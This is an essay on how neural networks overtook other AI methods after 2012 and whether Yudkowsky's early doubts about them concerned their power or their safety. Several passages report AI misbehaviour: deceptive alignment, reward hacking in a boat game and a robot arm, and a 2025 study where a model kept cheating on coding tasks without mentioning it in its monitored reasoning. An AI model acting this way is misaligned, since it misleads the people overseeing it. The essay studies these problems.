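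In 2009, Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues released ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs. Its annual contest began in 2010, with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. A program could name five categories for each photograph and was right if the correct one was among them. The winners in 2010 and 2011 both used hand-designed features with SVMs, and had error rates of 28.2 and 25.8 per cent. Even with a large data set, no one had yet entered a network that could beat these established methods.

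### The ImageNet result of 2012

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered the 2012 contest with a convolutional network now called AlexNet. It had about 60 million weights in eight layers, five of them convolutional. Krizhevsky trained it on two graphics cards for five to six days. Its rectified linear units made training several times faster than S-shaped units did. To limit overfitting, they trained it on shifted and mirrored pieces of the photographs. They also used dropout, which switched off half the units in two of the layers at random at each step so that no unit could rely on particular others.

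The winning entry got 15.3 per cent of the test photographs wrong, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, from the University of Tokyo. It averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger set of labelled ImageNet photographs. Averaging five networks trained only on the contest's data gave an error rate of 16.4 per cent, and a single such network got 18.2 per cent wrong, so the team would have won easily without the extra data or the averaging.

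The size of AlexNet's improvement only partly explains why its result persuaded people. AlexNet made about 42 per cent fewer errors than the runner-up, but on traffic signs Cireşan's networks had made 86 per cent fewer errors than the best method that was not a neural network. ImageNet mattered more to vision researchers because it used ordinary photographs and was a contest their own methods had been winning. The runner-up in 2012 did no better than the winner of 2011, which suggested those methods had stopped improving. The organisers also kept the test labels secret, so nobody could easily attribute the result to tuning on the test set.

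With 100,000 test photographs, luck was an implausible explanation for the network's win. It got about 10,900 more of them right than the runner-up, whereas in 2006 Hinton's network had classified only 15 more digits correctly than the SVM.

Krizhevsky also released his code, and other laboratories could repeat the result on consumer graphics cards. Within months Google bought the small company that Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had set up, reportedly for $44 million after an auction in which Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind also bid.

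Some vision researchers wanted to see the same improvement on PASCAL, where programs also had to find each object's position in the photograph. Ross Girshick, Jitendra Malik and others at Berkeley achieved it in late 2013 by training a network like AlexNet on ImageNet, then adjusting it with the much smaller set of PASCAL photographs. This improved the best score by more than 30 per cent. PASCAL's shortage of labelled photographs had therefore not been a permanent obstacle, even in 2007, because a network could learn most of its features from other pictures.

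### Who expected it

Researchers who built these networks expected growing computing power to change how they compared with other methods. Hinton and colleagues wrote in 2006 that methods trained only to classify were superior only where nobody could learn a good model of the data, and that these areas were "being eroded by Moore's law", the steady growth in what a chip can do. They noted that their network had about as many parameters as 0.002 cubic millimetres of mouse cortex, and suggested that matching human recognition of shapes might take much bigger networks. Cireşan's group wrote in 2010 that progress in hardware may be more important than progress in algorithms. Both groups had an interest in this conclusion, but their prediction that better hardware would help neural networks gain on other methods proved correct.

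Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had argued since the 1980s that AI was failing mainly for lack of computing power. In a 1998 article, he based an estimate of how much it would need on the retina, because scientists understood fairly well how it detects edges and motion. He calculated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to match it. Since the brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the part of the retina that does this work, he estimated that matching a whole brain would take roughly 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Moravec expected cheap computers to reach that speed in the 2020s, and consumer graphics cards had come close to it by 2022. His estimate gave no reason to favor neural networks over other kinds of programs, because it covered only computing power.

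Shane Legg, a New Zealand researcher then at the Gatsby Unit, a neuroscience institute in London that Hinton had founded, gave 2025 as the most likely year for AI of roughly human level in a blog post at the end of 2009, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). His average estimate was 2028, with a 90 per cent range from 2018 to 2036. He expected the fastest supercomputers to reach 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020, which happened about two years late. He had also read that graphics cards could train large deep belief networks about 100 times faster.

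Legg therefore thought computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle for much longer. Neuroscientists had told him they already had a good idea of how the brain learns from reward. The cortex was harder to explain, and he didn't expect neuroscientists to work it out soon enough to help, but he guessed that deep belief networks, or one of several other techniques he named, would be able to fill the cortex's role within ten years. He told a reader who wanted an introduction to the subject that many of Hinton's and Bengio's papers on deep belief networks were good.

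Carl Shulman, who also wrote for Overcoming Bias, objected that such a narrow range needed a good explanation of why other well-informed people, such as the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed computing, neuroscience and AI together had similar estimates, but admitted that they were probably a biased sample. Shulman's criticism was sound, because Legg's reasons for taking deep networks seriously were good but did not justify 90 per cent confidence in an 18-year period.

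Legg's forecast has held up well. Deep belief networks soon fell out of use, and none of the other techniques he named replaced them, but large layered networks came to do much of what he had hoped for. Five years before 2028, he still gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by that year, according to a profile on the legal website JD Supra.

Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. One of its first investors was Peter Thiel, whom Legg and Hassabis met through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. The founders were betting that general AI was possible soon, and that ideas from neuroscience and learning from reward would help build it. They were not betting on neural networks alone, although DeepMind's first famous program, which learned to play Atari games in 2013, was a convolutional network trained by reward.

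In his comment on *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Harris, who had run an AI laboratory at the chip maker Intel, pointed Yudkowsky to Sebastian Thrun and Andrew Ng at Stanford for robotics, and to Chris Manning, also at Stanford, for language. Yudkowsky answered that he had met Thrun but not the other two. Harris did not mention Hinton, LeCun or Bengio. Elsewhere on the blog, he wrote that Bayesian methods were at the root of impressive AI such as Thrun's vehicles, so he was not recommending neural networks. But his advice was better than he could have known, because Ng's group had written one of the papers on deep belief networks at NIPS in 2007, and published its work on graphics processors six months after the comment.

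Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who was active on LessWrong, followed Legg's forecasts closely but did not believe them. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, Branwen recalled reading Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil in the mid-2000s and finding it ludicrous that the right algorithm would appear once computers were fast enough. Branwen found the networks of Cireşan and Krizhevsky impressive but thought they might be an isolated success. Branwen's view changed gradually over the next eight years, as networks handled one new task after another, and GPT-3 finally convinced Branwen in 2020.

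## Whether the rationalist objection was to power or to safety

Branwen admits to having underestimated neural networks in the 2000s, but argued in 2022 that Yudkowsky never said such methods couldn't work, and had warned all along that they would be extremely dangerous when they did. Critics on LessWrong think Yudkowsky expected neural networks to fail. On the critics' reading, the networks' later success refuted his prediction, whereas on Branwen's it confirmed the part of his warning that said they would work.

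### The 2008 paper on global risk

Yudkowsky (2008) made the safety objection in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for an Oxford University Press book on global catastrophes. He circulated a draft in August 2006 (Yudkowsky, 2006), before he joked about neural networks on Overcoming Bias, so his concern with safety was not added after the jokes.

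The chapter is about what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals are reliably good for people. He argued that nobody could invent the friendly part at the last moment and add it to a finished design. Neural networks were his first example of an unsuitable starting point. They had grown more powerful through decades of small improvements, but users had no idea how a network made its decisions and could not easily find out. Their developers had not been thinking about the long-term problems of Friendly AI. He was describing the field fairly. Hinton said in 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer.

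Yudkowsky had a similar complaint about evolutionary programming, which makes random changes to programs and keeps the ones that do best on a test. A program produced this way usually does what its makers ask under the conditions they tested, but it may also do something else. He expected a powerful AI to rewrite its own code many times, and wanted every rewrite to preserve its goal exactly. If each rewrite has a 99.9 per cent chance of leaving the goal intact, the chance that it survives 1,000 rewrites is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

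He compared the situation to the Y2K problem, which arose because programmers had stored years as two digits without thinking about the year 2000. His "nightmare scenario" was that the field would develop mature, powerful and public techniques that could combine into an unfriendly AI, but that nobody could use to build a friendly one "without redoing the last three decades of AI work from scratch".

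This passage is the best evidence for Branwen's reading. Yudkowsky counted neural networks among the "most powerful current AI techniques", and the nightmare makes sense only if such techniques can lead to powerful AI. He also thought that the faster computers get, the less understanding it takes to build an AI. His extreme case was natural selection, which produced human intelligence through an enormous amount of trial and error, without any understanding. Faster computers therefore made it easier to build an AI without making it friendly, the one outcome he called unacceptable.

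Other passages in the chapter count against Branwen. Yudkowsky wrote that some early researchers had expected a network trained by backpropagation to be intelligent, and compared them to alchemists, who couldn't explain why their reagents should turn lead into gold and not gold into lead. He called it an "extremely questionable assumption" that large computers would make AI possible. He doubted that a thousand times as much computing power would produce anything like a thousand times as much intelligence, though he admitted that a mere doubt was unreliable when nobody could do the calculation.

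Even Yudkowsky's comparison with alchemy led to a point about safety. He feared that later researchers would pile up working algorithms they didn't understand until they had an intelligent program. Their hopes for its friendliness would then be as vague as the earlier hopes for intelligence. At the end of the chapter, he asked people to create AI as "the exact application of an exact art".

### The tank story

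The chapter distinguishes philosophical failure from technical failure. Philosophical failure means choosing the wrong thing to build, such as an AI programmed to bring about communism in the belief that this will make people happy. Technical failure means the code doesn't do what its author thinks it does. Yudkowsky illustrated technical failure with a story about a neural network the US Army wanted to use to spot camouflaged tanks.

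In his version, researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set, and it classified the other half perfectly. When the Pentagon tried it on different photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Their own test hadn't revealed the problem because the photographs they used for it had the same difference in weather.

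Yudkowsky warned in a footnote that the story might be apocryphal, and it almost certainly is. Branwen collected many versions for *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, and they differ in nearly every detail. Some have American and Soviet tanks, while another has real tanks and plywood ones. In one, the network learned the time of day from the shadows. In Minsky's, it learned a difference in how the laboratory had developed two rolls of film. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was telling the story by 1991, but no version can be traced to a report of the experiment.

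In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin told Yudkowsky in an email that the story came from him. About half a century earlier, Fredkin had heard a talk in Los Angeles about training a network to detect tanks, and had commented from the audience that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. Branwen suggests that the talk was about work at the electronics company Philco-Ford by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who published a paper in 1964 on recognising tanks in aerial photographs.

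That paper reports no such failure, and an earlier study for the project discussed a processing step that removes overall brightness. According to Kanal, the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, which would have made the rumour hard to rebut. Branwen's reconstruction is plausible, but there is no direct evidence that Fredkin heard Kanal or Randall speak.

The kind of error in the story does happen. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, has described a project to recognise 54 classes of insect from photographs of specimens in alcohol. His students photographed one class at a time, and the program learned to tell the classes apart by the bubbles in the alcohol, which differed from day to day. Other methods have the same weakness. In 2011 Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros took an SVM trained to recognise cars in ImageNet photographs and tested it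 on photographs from the PASCAL contest. Its accuracy fell from 57 to 36 per cent.

### Smiling faces

Yudkowsky's other example involved a far more capable machine. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had proposed building intelligent machines whose basic emotion would be love for all people. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build what those machines had learned into more intelligent ones, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever the intelligent machines had been doing.

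Yudkowsky asked whether a machine built to produce smiles would also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If it did, a superintelligent version might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Its makers would have no warning, because while the machine was still weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people.

In his August 2008 blog post *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky explained why training examples cannot rule this out. For example, there are 2⁴ = 16 black-and-white images of two pixels by two, and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. If a trainer labels ten of the images, 2⁶ = 64 ways of sorting all 16 still fit the labels. Each unlabelled image is a smile in 32 of these and a non-smile in the other 32, so its classification also depends on which patterns the learning method favours. Yudkowsky's own example used images of 256 by 256 pixels. There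 are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ such images, and the number of ways to sort them is 2 raised to that power.

The argument is sound, but it applies to every method that learns from examples, including SVMs and the Bayesian methods Yudkowsky preferred. It also doesn't show how often a machine and its trainer will disagree in practice.

A commenter also warned that an AI that could foresee its own later power would behave well mainly to trick its programmers, because it would gain very little from the few smiles it earned during training. AI safety researchers now call this deceptive alignment and regard it as one of their central problems.

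Branwen thinks people should stop telling the tank story, partly because it distracts from the more serious problem of giving a machine the wrong goal. More varied data usually corrects a network that has learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks, but a better learner does more harm when its goal is wrong. One of Branwen's examples is a program that got points for hitting targets in a boat-racing game and went in circles hitting them, never finishing the race.

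In another of Branwen's examples, a simulated robot arm took its rewards from a network trained to predict people's judgments. The arm learned to stop between the camera and its goal, where it only looked as if it had arrived. This was a real but small and harmless version of the smiley-face problem.

### The exchange with Hibbard

Hibbard read a draft of the chapter in 2006 and objected by email. He had never proposed using the Army's kind of network, and he thought any superintelligent machine could tell a smiley face from a person. He had also revised his plan in 2004 so that the machine would keep learning what happiness is, guided by people's agreement.

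Yudkowsky (2006) replied on 6 June that the problem applied to all learning from labelled examples. A "galactic-size neural network" trained on the same tank photographs would have given exactly the same result. The result was foolish only compared with what the programmers had wanted, and their wishes were not in the data.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, a statement on his website, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of confusing reinforcement learning with one particular algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. A reinforcement learning program learns from rewards which actions to take. Designers can build one in many ways, and a feed-forward network, in which signals travel only from input to output, is one possible component. Hibbard also thought that Yudkowsky contradicted himself by imagining an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human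 face.

Hibbard was right about the terminology, but Yudkowsky's argument did not depend on the type of network. The charge of contradiction also fails, because being able to tell two things apart does not mean sorting them the way someone else wants. As Yudkowsky later pointed out, a person sorting artworks might say that the *Mona Lisa* is obviously smiling, even though she is only paint.

In an email of 15 June, Hibbard accepted this distinction and gave a better reply. He argued that people agree about ordinary categories well enough to understand one another, so a machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn those categories too. Later evidence supports him on what machines can learn, since current language models can explain why a molecular smiley face is not a happy person.

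The evidence also supports Yudkowsky on the danger of using a learned category as a reward. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI trained language models to get high scores from a network that had learned to imitate a rater. The rater was a larger network standing in for a human. As training went on, the scores from the smaller network kept rising, while those from the larger one rose at first and then fell.

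Hibbard had also asked Yudkowsky directly whether he thought reinforcement learning would fail to produce intelligence or would produce intelligence without friendliness. Yudkowsky answered that by his own model of intelligence, what he called reinforcement learning was "not, in fact, adequate to intelligence", but that the failure he was "presently discussing" was the failure of friendliness. He therefore objected to both its power and its safety, at least in the case of reinforcement learning.

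Hibbard replied that if a method cannot produce intelligence, its friendliness is a "moot issue". That would follow only if Yudkowsky were certain the method would fail. Someone who thinks a method has a 10 per cent chance of leading to general AI, and that the result would have a 90 per cent chance of being disastrous, strongly doubts the method's power but still sees a 9 per cent chance of disaster from it. Someone else can expect a method to be both effective and safe, as Hibbard did with reinforcement learning. The two objections are logically independent, so a clear warning about safety does not show that Yudkowsky had no doubts about power.

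Yudkowsky based both objections on his belief that people have to understand intelligence before they build it. By his own account of hardware, faster computers would steadily weaken the objection about power but not the one about safety.

### What each reading predicts

The dispute resumed on LessWrong in 2023, in the comments under Yudkowsky's 2007 post on originality. A critic listed his mocking remarks about neural networks and asked how likely he would have been to write each one if he had expected the networks to work. A defender replied that Yudkowsky was mainly attacking sales talk and careless reasoning, and that he had praised the running robot with simulated neurons in one of the posts. The critic answered that Yudkowsky had admired the robot because its design was well understood.

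The critic's question is a good test of both readings if the list also includes the passages that favour the defence.

| What Yudkowsky wrote | If he expected neural networks to fail | If he objected only on safety grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks are stand-alone tools, and intelligence needs many specialised parts (2002) | Expected | Surprising |
| Reinforcement learning is not adequate to intelligence (2006) | Expected | Surprising |
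| Powerful but opaque methods could leave the field unable to build safe AI (2008) | Somewhat surprising | Expected |
| Faster computers reduce the understanding needed to build AI (2008) | Somewhat surprising | Expected |
| Evolving an AI or scanning a brain would eventually work, with no such concession for neural networks (2008) | Expected | Surprising |
| Training a network on won and lost games is too simple a way to get a chess player (2008) | Expected | Surprising |

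The remark about chess comes from *Magical Categories*, where Yudkowsky wrote that people in the 1950s believed AI might be that simple, but "this turned out not to be the case". This can only be a doubt about power, since a network that plays chess badly is not dangerous. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind built something close to what he had ridiculed. They trained a network with 270 million weights on positions from 10 million games, and it played fast games at grandmaster level without searching ahead. A chess engine had scored the positions, so the network learned from more than wins and losses.

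Branwen's claim is defensible if taken literally, since Yudkowsky did not say in the chapter or the blog posts that neural networks could never lead to general AI. But he could have thought it possible without expecting it. Someone who disagreed with Branwen in 2022 had the impression that Yudkowsky thought logical and Bayesian methods were more powerful as well as safer, and the table supports that impression. Branwen has since written that both of them, along with nearly everyone else on LessWrong who looked at neural networks, were wrong about the timing. Expecting a method to work much later than it did also means doubting its power, though less strongly.

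The defender on LessWrong suggested that if Yudkowsky had foreseen what neural networks would do, he would probably have kept quiet to avoid encouraging dangerous research. The critic replied that someone with this worry could have avoided the subject or published a cryptographic hash of his prediction, a short code that would let him prove later what he had written without revealing it at the time. The defender did not claim that Yudkowsky had foreseen anything, and without a record from the time there is no reason to believe that he did.

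A better argument for the defence was that the networks of 2007 did not point to the later revolution, which needed other ideas, such as the transformer, then ten years away. But supporters of neural networks in 2007 thought the research was promising. They did not expect the existing networks to become intelligent without more of it. LeCun later credited many of the field's successes to larger networks and more data. The defender agreed that the episode was evidence against Yudkowsky's judgment of which research would work, though not necessarily against his judgment of which would be safe.

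Yudkowsky has also described a doubt of his own about power, telling the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2023 that he had not thought stacking more transformer layers would lead all the way to general AI. GPT-4 had already gone further than he had expected that approach to go, and he agreed that his intuition had been wrong. He was talking about a much later kind of network, so this is only indirect evidence of what he thought in 2008.

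On this evidence, Yudkowsky probably thought neural networks were unlikely to lead to general AI, and would be a terrible way to reach it if they did. His safety objection was sincere, and he wrote it down years before neural networks became powerful. But it doesn't explain the remarks about chess, reinforcement learning or specialised parts, which only make sense as doubts about how powerful neural networks could be.

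### Opacity in 2026

Researchers can now answer some questions about what happens inside a neural network, but Yudkowsky was right that making one transparent would not be easy. In 2024 Anthropic found millions of patterns of activity in one of its language models that correspond to recognisable concepts. Strengthening one of them made the model talk constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge. The next year its researchers traced some of the steps by which a model produces an answer, and found that it chose a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. By their own estimate, the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Another approach is to monitor the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that this caught cheating on programming tasks far more often than monitoring the model's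 actions alone. But when they trained a model not to write about cheating, it often kept cheating without mentioning it. Monitoring written reasoning also cannot detect reasoning that a model doesn't write down. As of 2026, nobody can examine a large model's weights and establish what it will try to do in a new situation, which is what Yudkowsky wanted to know about the machine that learned from smiles.

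## Whether the rationalists repeated the field's error or made their own

Most people who knew the subject in 2008 doubted that neural networks would become powerful, so some critics treat Yudkowsky's doubt as an ordinary opinion of its time. Others think he also made mistakes that machine learning researchers did not, chiefly about computer hardware. Staff of his institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reply that his opinion of neural networks hardly mattered, because his main argument was that any AI much more intelligent than people would be extremely dangerous.

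### An ordinary opinion in 2008

Clara Collier edits the magazine *Asterisk* and calls herself a rationalist. In *More Was Possible* (Collier, 2025), she reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares. She wrote that Yudkowsky was very skeptical of neural networks for years, "like mainstream AI researchers at the time", and credited him for admitting the mistake. She was more troubled that his conclusions stayed the same when the technology changed.

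In a 2009 podcast with Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that AI more intelligent than people might be thousands of years away. In *On being wrong about AI* (2023), he admitted that he should have taken the possibility of rapid progress more seriously. He had taken several AI courses between 1998 and 2003, and recalled that hardly any experts foresaw what neural networks would do after 2012. By Aaronson's account, Yudkowsky didn't foresee it either. He expected someone to discover a revolutionary "key" to AI, but the progress came from making neural networks larger.

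The theorist Mikhail Belkin commented under Aaronson's post that in 2010, before he showed that kernel machines can fit noise and still generalize, he and his colleagues thought they understood learning theory reasonably well. That understanding implied that such progress "should have been impossible with any methods in the foreseeable future" and that new methods might take 100 or 1,000 years to develop. Another commenter had used neural networks in particle physics 20 years earlier, when his group built special hardware to train "huge" networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

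Belkin's comment is strong evidence for Collier's view, because Belkin knew the mathematics far better than Yudkowsky did and was at least as pessimistic. However, people who comment on a blog post about being wrong are not a representative sample.

Yudkowsky shared most machine learning researchers' low opinion of neural networks but disagreed with them about the future of AI. They set general AI aside as too remote or too vague to work on, while he thought it would probably arrive within the century and might kill everyone. In the 2009 podcast, he was incredulous when Aaronson suggested it might take thousands of years. One commenter told Aaronson that he had been wrong for the right reasons, and Yudkowsky right for the wrong ones. Aaronson judged himself more harshly, saying he had demanded proof only from people who predicted dramatic change and had treated his own ignorance as a reason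 to expect none.

### The reasons compared

The rationalists repeated the field's error only if they came to doubt neural networks for similar reasons. The table compares the main reasons for doubting neural networks before 2012.

| Reason for doubt | Machine learning researchers | Early rationalists | How it fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training may stop at a bad local minimum | Common | Rare | True in the worst case, but seldom a problem in large networks |
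| No useful guarantee of generalization | Common among theorists | Absent | The old bounds were useless, but networks generalized anyway |
| Too many settings to tune | Common | Absent | Fair for deep networks until about 2010 |
| Other methods do better on small data sets | Common | Mentioned by commenters | Often still true, but much larger data sets became available |
| Nobody can tell how a network decides | Common | Common | Still largely true, but did not limit what networks could do |
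| Promoters exaggerate | Common | Common | Fair, but says little about the method |
| Resembling the brain proves little | Held by Bishop and others | Central | Correct, but no reason to expect failure |
| People must understand intelligence before building it | Rare | Central | Wrong about power, unsettled about safety |
| Hardware matters much less than algorithms | Often assumed, seldom argued | Central | Wrong about the years since 2012 |

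The researchers' technical reasons barely appear in Yudkowsky's writing. He explained backpropagation correctly and said that it worked well, but he did not complain about local minima, compare error rates or discuss Vapnik's bounds. He therefore can't have been repeating the researchers' case in any detail, though he may have picked up their tastes. His examples of good AI research were Pearl's graphical models and Thrun's probabilistic robots, which many machine learning researchers also admired in 2008.

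Both groups objected that neural networks were opaque, but Hastie and his co-authors considered this an inconvenience for data miners' clients, while Yudkowsky considered it a danger. Yudkowsky's objection has lasted better, because the clients mostly came to accept predictions without explanations once the predictions were good enough.

The demand for understanding was closer to the rationalists' own error. Even researchers who were proud of their "principled" methods did not think that anyone had to explain intelligence before a program could show any. Hawkins did, but he was an outsider too. Belkin and Yudkowsky both expected too much of theory. Belkin trusted an existing theory that turned out to explain less than he thought, while Yudkowsky was waiting for a theory that nobody had and underestimated how far engineers could get without it.

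### Algorithms and hardware

Yudkowsky's views on hardware come mostly from his debate with Hanson about how suddenly AI would overtake people. The debate began on Overcoming Bias in 2008, continued in person in 2011 and ended with essays in 2013. Yudkowsky expected a "FOOM", in which an AI improves its own design and becomes far more intelligent than anything else within weeks or hours. Hanson expected many AIs and companies to improve together over a longer period.

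In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn searched the roughly 700 pages of this debate for predictions that later events had tested. 1a3orn concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better overall, and considered hardware one of Yudkowsky's clearest mistakes. Yudkowsky had ranked the quality of a mind's design above its size and speed. He gave a "rough estimate" that a mind about as intelligent as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996, and thought a superintelligent designer could manage with substantially less computing power.

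He based this partly on biology. A human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, but people can do science and chimpanzees can't, so he attributed most of the difference to better algorithms. But the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel reported in 2009 that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. By her count, it looks more like a scaled-up primate brain than a new design, though neuron counts can't rule out important differences in wiring.

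Yudkowsky was right that algorithms can replace a great deal of hardware, as shown by AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Training it took about 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. A good desktop computer of 1996 could do at most about 200 million a second, so it would have needed nearly 80 years. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that better algorithms had cut the computation needed to match AlexNet's accuracy by a factor of 44 in seven years. With those algorithms, the 1996 desktop could train an equally accurate network in under two years, if it had enough memory.

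But researchers found those algorithms by running thousands of experiments on fast computers, and they used the computation they saved to train larger networks. According to 1a3orn, the computation used in machine learning doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020. That is 16 doublings, or about a 65,000-fold increase. Hans Gundlach and colleagues reported in 2025 that many of the best-known improvements to language models save little computation in small models, and that most of the total gain came from changes that help only at large scale. If so, a small team with a cheap computer could not have found most of these improvements, or benefited much if it had.

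Yudkowsky never denied that large computers could play a part, and he told Hanson that he couldn't rule out a large agency using huge amounts of hardware from the start. He has since suggested that AI needs so much computation because of researchers' limitations, not because computer science requires it. This may be true, since nobody has proved that a 1996 desktop couldn't run an intelligent program, and the human brain runs on about 20 watts. But what an ideal designer could do is a poor guide to what real designers will do. 1a3orn makes this point by asking how much the 2010s would have surprised a believer in each view. Someone who believed Yudkowsky would have been very surprised to see companies compete for graphics processors.

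This mistake is odd because Yudkowsky had written in his 2008 chapter on global risk that faster computers reduce the understanding needed to build an AI. He used this principle to warn about safety but gave it little weight when he imagined how AI would arrive.

Most machine learning researchers did not predict how important hardware would be either. In 2019 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, complained that AI researchers had repeatedly tried to build their own knowledge into their systems, and that simpler methods using more computation had then done better. But machine learning researchers did not usually argue that hardware was unimportant, and some, including Hinton and Cireşan's group, had said in print that it would help neural networks.

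### Other predictions in the debate

Hanson won the argument about hardware, but not because he believed in neural networks. He thought Cyc, a hand-built collection of common-sense facts, was promising, and 1a3orn judges that Yudkowsky was obviously right to dismiss it. Yudkowsky also did slightly better by expecting AI before anyone could scan and simulate a human brain.

Hanson was closer than Yudkowsky to being right about whether AI designs would become more alike. At conferences on general AI, Yudkowsky saw designs so different that none could use what another had learned. He thought even two AIs with the same design would form their concepts separately and end up thinking in different languages. Hanson replied that most technologies start out in many varieties and then converge, as cars did. Neural networks, and transformers in particular, have since replaced most of the alternatives,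 and engineers routinely reuse part of one network in another. They can even merge two image generators by averaging their weights.

Averaging works because both generators started as copies of the same trained network. Networks trained from different random starts usually can't be merged this way. In LeCun's two-weight example, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are both perfect solutions, but their average, (0, 0), is useless. Yudkowsky had identified a real difficulty, but he overestimated how much it would matter, because engineers can start from a shared network or train a small connecting layer between two different ones.

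The evidence is more mixed on whether an AI would need accumulated human knowledge. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as support for his view that a good design could do without centuries of human skill. Hanson replied that he had always expected narrow programs to do this. 1a3orn pointed out that GPT-4 and similar models, which are far more general, learned from a large share of everything people have written. 1a3orn also said that the programs that played the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 needed human data to get started. That is right for StarCraft II, but OpenAI's Dota 2 program learned by playing against itself, with rewards and some routines that its engineers designed.

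Some of Yudkowsky's predictions are hard to check because he remembers them differently from the record. He said in a later conversation that he had told Hanson a general AI would be possible because people design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex". He added that GPT-3 had turned out to be even simpler and more general than he had argued. 1a3orn searched the text of the debate and did not find this argument. Yudkowsky did write that an AI able to do a human job such as biology research would be able to learn many others, but this prediction about the breadth of an AI's abilities doesn't imply that a simple design would be enough.

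### Yudkowsky's wider record

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people should not give Yudkowsky's forecasts more weight than those of other thoughtful people who have studied AI risk for a long time. He looked back to 2001, when Yudkowsky apparently expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. The institute was also developing a programming language for this AI, called Flare, and promised in the documentation that it would solve problems no other language realistically could. In 2005 Yudkowsky wrote that the successor to his theory in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* might let a very small group of brilliant people build the AI.

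These plans are better evidence of a separate error than anything Yudkowsky wrote about neural networks. Few machine learning researchers in 2005 thought that a handful of programmers with the right theory could build a general AI within a few years. Branwen replied to Garfinkel that the theory isn't mistaken just because deep learning works differently. Garfinkel answered that nobody had since built anything significant on the theory, which is a fair test of one that was supposed to be nearly ready for use.

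Garfinkel also examined why Yudkowsky had expected a few insights to be enough, and found four main arguments in the debate:

- A person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte.
- The brain doesn't look very complicated compared with a computer operating system.
- A small change in design seems to separate people from chimpanzees.
- Natural selection is a simple process, yet it produced the human mind.

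These are reasonable grounds for thinking that a short program can lead to intelligence. They fit neural networks well, since the code for training a language model is short compared with an operating system. But Yudkowsky also drew conclusions from them about the resources the process would need, and the genome and natural selection are poor evidence that it would need few. Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals, and a child needs years of experience.

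By 2008 the leading approach to AI was to fit statistical models to data, and researchers at Google were arguing that more data often beats a more elegant model. Garfinkel thinks that Yudkowsky's emphasis on writing code instead of training reflected the leading approach at the time, which would make it partly the field's error, but this account doesn't match the textbooks of the period. Yudkowsky's picture of a few programmers in a basement was closer to the small community trying to build general AI, which most machine learning researchers ignored.

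Garfinkel called his own examples cherry-picked and said that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He had not read all the works he discussed, and thought there was about an even chance that he would later want to correct something. Yudkowsky was only 21 in 2001. In later reflections on *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel said that in a second version he would either drop the general claim about deference or defend it more explicitly. The examples show that Yudkowsky made bold technical forecasts that failed, but not how often, because Garfinkel chose them for having failed.

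### Whether the type of AI mattered

The strongest defence of Yudkowsky is that he misjudged neural networks but that this doesn't matter much. A MIRI employee made this case in late 2025, when readers of an online forum questioned the institute's appeal for donations. According to the employee, Yudkowsky had always been fairly agnostic about how anyone would build a general AI. Some of his guesses about which methods would work were wrong, but the employee argued that the danger came from a system's power and the difficulty of controlling its goals. The employee compared this to playing against Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human. People can easily predict that it will beat them even though they can't predict its moves.

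The defence also holds that neural networks made the problem worse. Yudkowsky had argued that people would struggle to make an AI safe even if they understood every part of it, and companies then trained systems that nobody understood.

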